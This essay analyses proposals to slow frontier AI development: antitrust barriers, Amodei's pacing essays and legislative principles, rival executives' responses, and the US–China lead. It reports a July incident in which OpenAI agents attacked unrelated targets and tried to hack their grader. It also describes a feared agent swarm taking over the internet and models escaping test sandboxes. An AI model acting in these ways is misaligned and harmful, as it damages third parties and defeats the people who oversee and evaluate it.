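In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to organise safety talks without one. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller is less hostile to the companies but also thinks they can legally do more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

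The companies' conduct supports part of this criticism. Without an antitrust exemption, they have exchanged jailbreaks, tested one another's models and planned a standards authority. Antitrust law also doesn't stop a company from finishing its own tests, so a company that skips them can't fairly blame the law.

The law does seem to slow routine cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers, who can't easily let researchers directly contact their counterparts at a rival. If every conversation needs legal approval, researchers will have few chances to build the trust that the Asilomar participants hoped for. The article comes from people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the Schiff–Banks bill, so they have reason to stress this obstacle. A clear list of permitted topics might solve much of the problem without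 a new law.

The leading developers' response to the copying of American models through distillation is better evidence that their fear of antitrust law is genuine, because they have a commercial reason to cooperate against copying. Yet Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect copying and, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. If the law were only an excuse for avoiding safety work, the companies would have ignored it here.

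Some measures against copying would require rival developers to restrict their products together. For example, a developer might first offer a powerful model only to trusted customers, so that nobody else could copy it. This achieves little if a rival sells an equally powerful model to everyone. An agreement to restrict both models could work, but it would look like a limit on output.

A joint pause carries serious legal risk, so a company has good reason to want protection before signing. It could still show its sincerity by submitting a specific plan to the Justice Department and publishing the department's response. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the groups behind *Pacing the Frontier*, argued in a statement released by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) that legal protection would take away developers' "excuse for staying silent" about dangers.

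An exemption could also change the incentives to race. At present, neither Alder nor Birch could rely on a court to enforce an illegal agreement to test their models. With an exemption, they could probably write a binding contract requiring a team that skips the tests to compensate one that runs them. In their prisoner's dilemma, a payment of 3 points would reduce the payoff for skipping alone from 12 to 9, less than the 10 each earns if both test, and raise the payoff for testing alone from 0 to 3. Each would then test if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to test. With a payment of 5, testing alone would earn 5, more than the 4 each earns if both skip, so each would do best by testing whatever it expected the other to do. The contract would work only if an auditor could prove a breach, and it would not bind a third developer that refused to sign.

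## Agreements to slow the pace of development

Even if the law let rival developers agree to slow down, they would still have to decide what to slow. They could hold back training, sales or the use of AI to build better AI.

In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow or pause development together (Quartz, 2026). Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown because "Elon Musk would never slow down".

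In a letter dated 4 September, legislators in the New York State Assembly (2026) also urged all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. They said the framework would not replace government action, but that AI was likely to move faster than government could. Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* eight days later.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him that investing in safety was no longer enough. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, in the July security incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months,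 or by September 2027 at the latest, a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He had seen little sense in the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so he thought researchers would have learned little from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, he thought the models provided plenty of evidence about what goes wrong, and that even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good answer to people who ask what a delay is for, but the extra time would help only if companies spent it on safety, and a limit on speed alone wouldn't make them do so.

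Anthropic took the first step alone when it promised to admit outside evaluators. The second step requires cooperation from the other developers in democratic countries, and the third requires cooperation from rival governments.

For the second step, Amodei wanted regulation to cover every American frontier developer, so that none loses customers by being careful. He wanted voluntary standards in the meantime. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the mechanism Amodei preferred, a series of capability "checkpoints". Suppose Alder's new model can break out of the sealed environments in which developers commonly test their models. Before selling it, Alder would need a certificate that the model was properly aligned. A weaker model would need no certificate, so a checkpoint delays only the models that seem dangerous.

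Amodei thought companies could more easily get around limits on ingredients, such as the computing power used in training. A company can still reach the same capability if it finds more efficient methods. But measuring computing power is much easier than certifying alignment, which requires an evaluator to judge how a model will behave outside the test.

The third step has four levels, which Amodei expected to be progressively harder to agree with China.

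| Agreement | Amodei's view of its chances |
|---|---|
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons | Feasible |
| Testing before release, through a global standards body | Hard to enforce |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Barely possible |
| Full pause | Unlikely any time soon |

The easiest agreement would be a ban on AI-designed germs, because neither government needs them to stay ahead. But it would do the least to slow the race, since both could carry on developing AI as fast as before. A speed limit on AI development would slow the race directly. Amodei's model for it was SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their nuclear missile launchers. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. A speed limit would be harder to verify, because satellites can't show whether a data centre is answering customers' questions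 or improving the next model.

### What the other executives endorsed

The heads of three rival developers answered within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounts in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

| Executive | What he endorsed on 12 September | What he left open |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | Every specific measure |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The need to pace, and outside evaluators | How much to slow down, and when |
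| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction of the essay | The details, which he said "need working through" |

Musk's reply was the most surprising, since he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman went furthest. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he also told employees OpenAI was considering slowing its development. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had publicly opposed a slowdown two days before the essay appeared.

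None of the three executives said how much to slow down. If Alder thinks pacing means going 10% slower and Birch thinks it means 50%, each can keep the promise as it understands it and still seem to the other to be cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold each other to a known threshold, but the executives had yet to agree on one. Their statements still had some value, because each developer now knew that the others would say publicly that the pace was too fast. Before that Saturday, anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI who wanted to slow down had to assume that Musk would refuse.

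### From a voluntary pact to a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the main provisions:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
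- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
- Every frontier company would have to admit evaluators with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.
- Government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

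The newest idea is a waiting period before a developer can use a new model to help build the next one. Suppose a developer called Alder finishes a much stronger model on 1 March. Under a 90-day wait, Alder could still sell the model once it passed its tests, but its researchers would have to develop the next one with older tools until 30 May. They would have three months to find faults in the new model before using it to help design its successor.

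The rule's effect depends largely on how it defines "significantly", because Alder could improve its model in many small steps and argue that none was large enough to start a wait. A company could also sell its new model during the wait to customers who build AI themselves, so the rule would have to cover those customers too.

Amodei wanted the government to follow a well-defined procedure before blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. He had reason to care about this because, according to Parekh, in June the government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days, days after Amodei asked that it have the power to block dangerous AI. The decision was based on a report of a jailbreak that outside experts believed applied to every frontier model.

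Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, supports the power to block but doubts any procedure could make the decisions uncontroversial, because the science of assessing these risks is too immature. His group would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. This is the same disagreement as over checkpoints and ingredients. Amodei's approach would slow a dangerous model and leave a safe one alone, provided someone can tell them apart. The cap would slow both, but an inspector could check it without settling how dangerous either model was.

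Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes two further conditions. Amodei wanted any federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they complied with the law. A company that only wanted protection from stricter states and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for either.

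### What the companies did

Anthropic announced two steps of its own along with the November essay. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

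Lifland's group estimated how much such measures would delay the point at which AI can do all AI research as well as the best humans, and the point at which it can do nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait for every company | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

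The figures are medians from very uncertain forecasts. Those for the legal wait also rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The six-week delay to pretraining is estimated by the same method to put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. He still welcomes the 14-day wait, partly because it gives a company practice in waiting.

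Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was much less impressed. He had compared Amodei's September plan to driving towards a canyon in fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After the November essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85 instead of 50. If six more generations of Claude separated today's models from a dangerous one, waiting 14 days for each would delay the dangerous model by only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during every wait.

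Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing that autumn, selling shares at $83 each. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the price briefly fell below that in the last week of November. On the day of the second essay, it rose about 8%, to $98.85. Investors evidently did not expect 14 days to cost Anthropic much.

OpenAI made a larger financial sacrifice. Altman said in September that it would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That is a costlier signal than a post on X, though a company may have several reasons to delay a listing. OpenAI had also postponed its Astra model in early September to strengthen its safeguards. The postponement was short, and by late November computer scientists outside the company were publishing results from a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

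Google's parent company had been publicly traded for years, so Google had no listing to delay. By then Hassabis chaired Google DeepMind and Koray Kavukcuoglu ran it. In late November, The News International reported that Kavukcuoglu had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Amodei had wanted to limit this process, and Hassabis had seemed to agree that it should slow down. Musk had promised nothing in September that could be checked against SpaceXAI's later actions.

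### Whether the leaders would gain

On the night of 12 September, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for government. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. The next morning Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*).

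The companies can reply that slowing down alone achieves little, as Gan's model suggests. But Sacks had a point, because they could do something without a law, and Anthropic did eleven weeks later. Its modest steps make it harder to dismiss the whole plan as a trick. According to Axios, however, Sacks called the November proposals regulatory capture too.

Whether the leaders would gain depends on which part of the plan becomes law. Mandatory tests and audits burden small developers most. The 60–90 day wait slows the leaders and lets others catch up, because it begins only when a company has trained a significantly stronger frontier model. A company that wanted only to protect its position would therefore ask for the tests but not the wait.

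Which companies a law covers also matters. In October, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported Sacks's complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as a frontier model. Sacks expected it to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually, because more companies will pass a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. He also wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. On that point, at least, he and Amodei disagree about a number that Congress could change, for instance by raising it every year.

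Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and for that reason doesn't think the industry should police itself (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. His summary of the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), adds that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the listing. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who have government penalties behind them.

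The November plan would address much of this objection by making evaluators compulsory and letting government block a model. But none of it was law, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Karpf wanted government to restrain the companies, while Johnson and Sacks wanted the companies to restrain themselves. As long as this disagreement continues, each developer can say it is waiting for someone else. The Democrats' victory in the midterm elections may change this when the new Congress meets in January 2027, although a bill would still need Donald Trump's signature.

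### China and the case for racing

People who want the United States to race usually argue that someone will build extremely powerful AI, that whoever builds it first will gain a decisive military and economic advantage, and that China will not slow down. They conclude that if American companies slow down, they will only hand that advantage to China.

Amodei accepts much of this. He wrote in September that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects that hadn't slowed would pull ahead. He therefore wanted to extend that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and by cracking down on smuggling, distillation and the theft of model weights. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

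In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the second step. They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the loser, and they argue that racing makes catastrophe more likely. They say it leaves less time for safety research to work and could raise the risk of nuclear war, because a country that fears permanent defeat may act dangerously. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much less risk.

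In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes a related criticism of Amodei. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when a country's power also depends on factories, energy, minerals and alliances. He also asks why, if AI did become strong enough to outweigh all of those, we should assume that the United States would still control it.

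These are good arguments against speeding up to win, but weaker arguments for one country slowing down alone, because it could lose a great deal without being completely dominated. Someone who wants to race also has to explain how the winner would keep control of what it had built, and a lead of a few months leaves little time to learn how.

Lifland's group draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. It thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead could last, so a deal with China is probably necessary. The group would stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Stopping unilaterally risks giving up part of the lead for nothing,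 but without some visible sacrifice, Chinese officials have as much reason as Sacks does to suspect a trick.

Amodei wants China's cooperation, but he also supports export controls that treat it as an enemy. The controls may lengthen the lead and so give American companies more time to be careful. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war. Amodei's November essay mentions that the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Limited cooperation was therefore possible despite the controls, though a hotline requires much less of either side than a speed limit would.

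### A 90-day wait and a three-month lead

How long the leading developers can wait depends on how far behind their competitors are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale.

By the simplest calculation, if the leading American developers made no progress for 90 days while the Chinese developer continued at its usual speed, they would lose a lead of about 90 days. A 60-day wait would leave them about 30 days ahead, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would leave them about 76 days ahead.

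But a company doesn't stand still while it waits, because its researchers can still use older models. Let *w* be the length of the wait in days, and *f* the company's speed during the wait as a share of its normal speed. The progress it loses is then

w × (1 − f).

If the company works at half speed during a 90-day wait, it loses 45 days of progress, which is half of its 90-day lead. At 80% of normal speed, it loses 18 days and keeps a 72-day lead. However, the company would have to wait again after each major new model. With two such models a year and work at half speed during each wait, it would lose the whole lead in twelve months.

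This calculation assumes that the follower makes progress independently, which may not be true. Developers that are behind learn from the leaders' published work and may train on the outputs of their models. If Kimi's developer could only copy, it would slow down whenever the leaders did and stay three months behind however long they waited. If half of its progress came from copying, the leaders would lose only about 22 days of their lead instead of 45. Nobody has measured this share well, and it matters more to the result than the exact length of the wait. The share could also fall as the follower catches up, because it would have less left to copy and more reason to do its own research.

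The three-month estimate also covers only models that people can buy or download. The leading American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, and the 60–90 day wait applies to using such models inside the company. Their lead may therefore be longer, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much. The lead also varies by skill. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, one of Amodei's greatest concerns. Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to who has the chips to run millions of copies of a model.

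Even by a generous estimate, the American lead over China is shorter than the slowdown Amodei wanted. He hoped to gain a year or two for safety research, but also said that the slowdown could be no longer than the lead. A year is about four times the gap that Raschka measured and nearly twice the one that Epoch measured in cybersecurity. Unless export controls lengthen the lead a great deal or China slows down too, American companies could slow down for perhaps only a few months. That might be enough to finish tests and fix known faults, but it is much less time than Amodei thought the problem required.

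Some of the developers trailing the leaders are American. Raschka put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind. Once Amazon's models became strong enough, Congress could make the company wait on the same terms as Anthropic. Congress can't do that to a company in Beijing, and once a developer anywhere has released a model's weights, nobody can make the people who download them wait.

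### Where voluntary restraint runs out

Amodei thinks a culture of competing on safety can achieve a lot. In the November essay he describes using recruitment to spread good practice. When candidates tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the policy. Mowshowitz likes the method but worries that candidates may name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give the other companies a false idea of what recruits care about.

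A reputation for care can make up for the progress a developer loses by waiting, but only if the wait is short enough. Suppose that this reputation brings Alder staff and customers worth 20 days of progress, and that Alder works at half speed while waiting. In a 14-day wait it loses 7 days, so it gains overall even if Birch never waits. In a 90-day wait it loses 45 days. Alder would then need to know that Birch was waiting too, and if it would still gain by cheating, it would also need to face a penalty for doing so.

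Anthropic's choices fit this pattern. It adopted a 14-day wait and asked Congress to impose one four to six times as long. The company has as strong a safety culture as any in the industry, and it had just raised money from investors who were unlikely to object to a two-week delay. If Anthropic won't wait 60 days alone, its rivals probably won't either.

Enforcement is also necessary where nobody outside a company can see what it is doing. Customers notice when a model goes on sale, but they can't tell which model helped design it. An inspector would need access to the company's internal records and the power to impose a penalty greater than the value of the progress gained by breaking the agreement. Culture would still matter, because the inspector would depend on engineers to say truthfully which tools they had used. But reporting a breach does little unless someone has the power to act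 on the report.

Congress could give an American agency that power, but nobody has it over both the United States and China. Under a speed limit, each government would have to detect the other's breaches early enough to respond, probably by letting its own companies speed up again. The means of detecting breaches don't yet exist, so the employees who signed the July letter asked the US government to help develop them.
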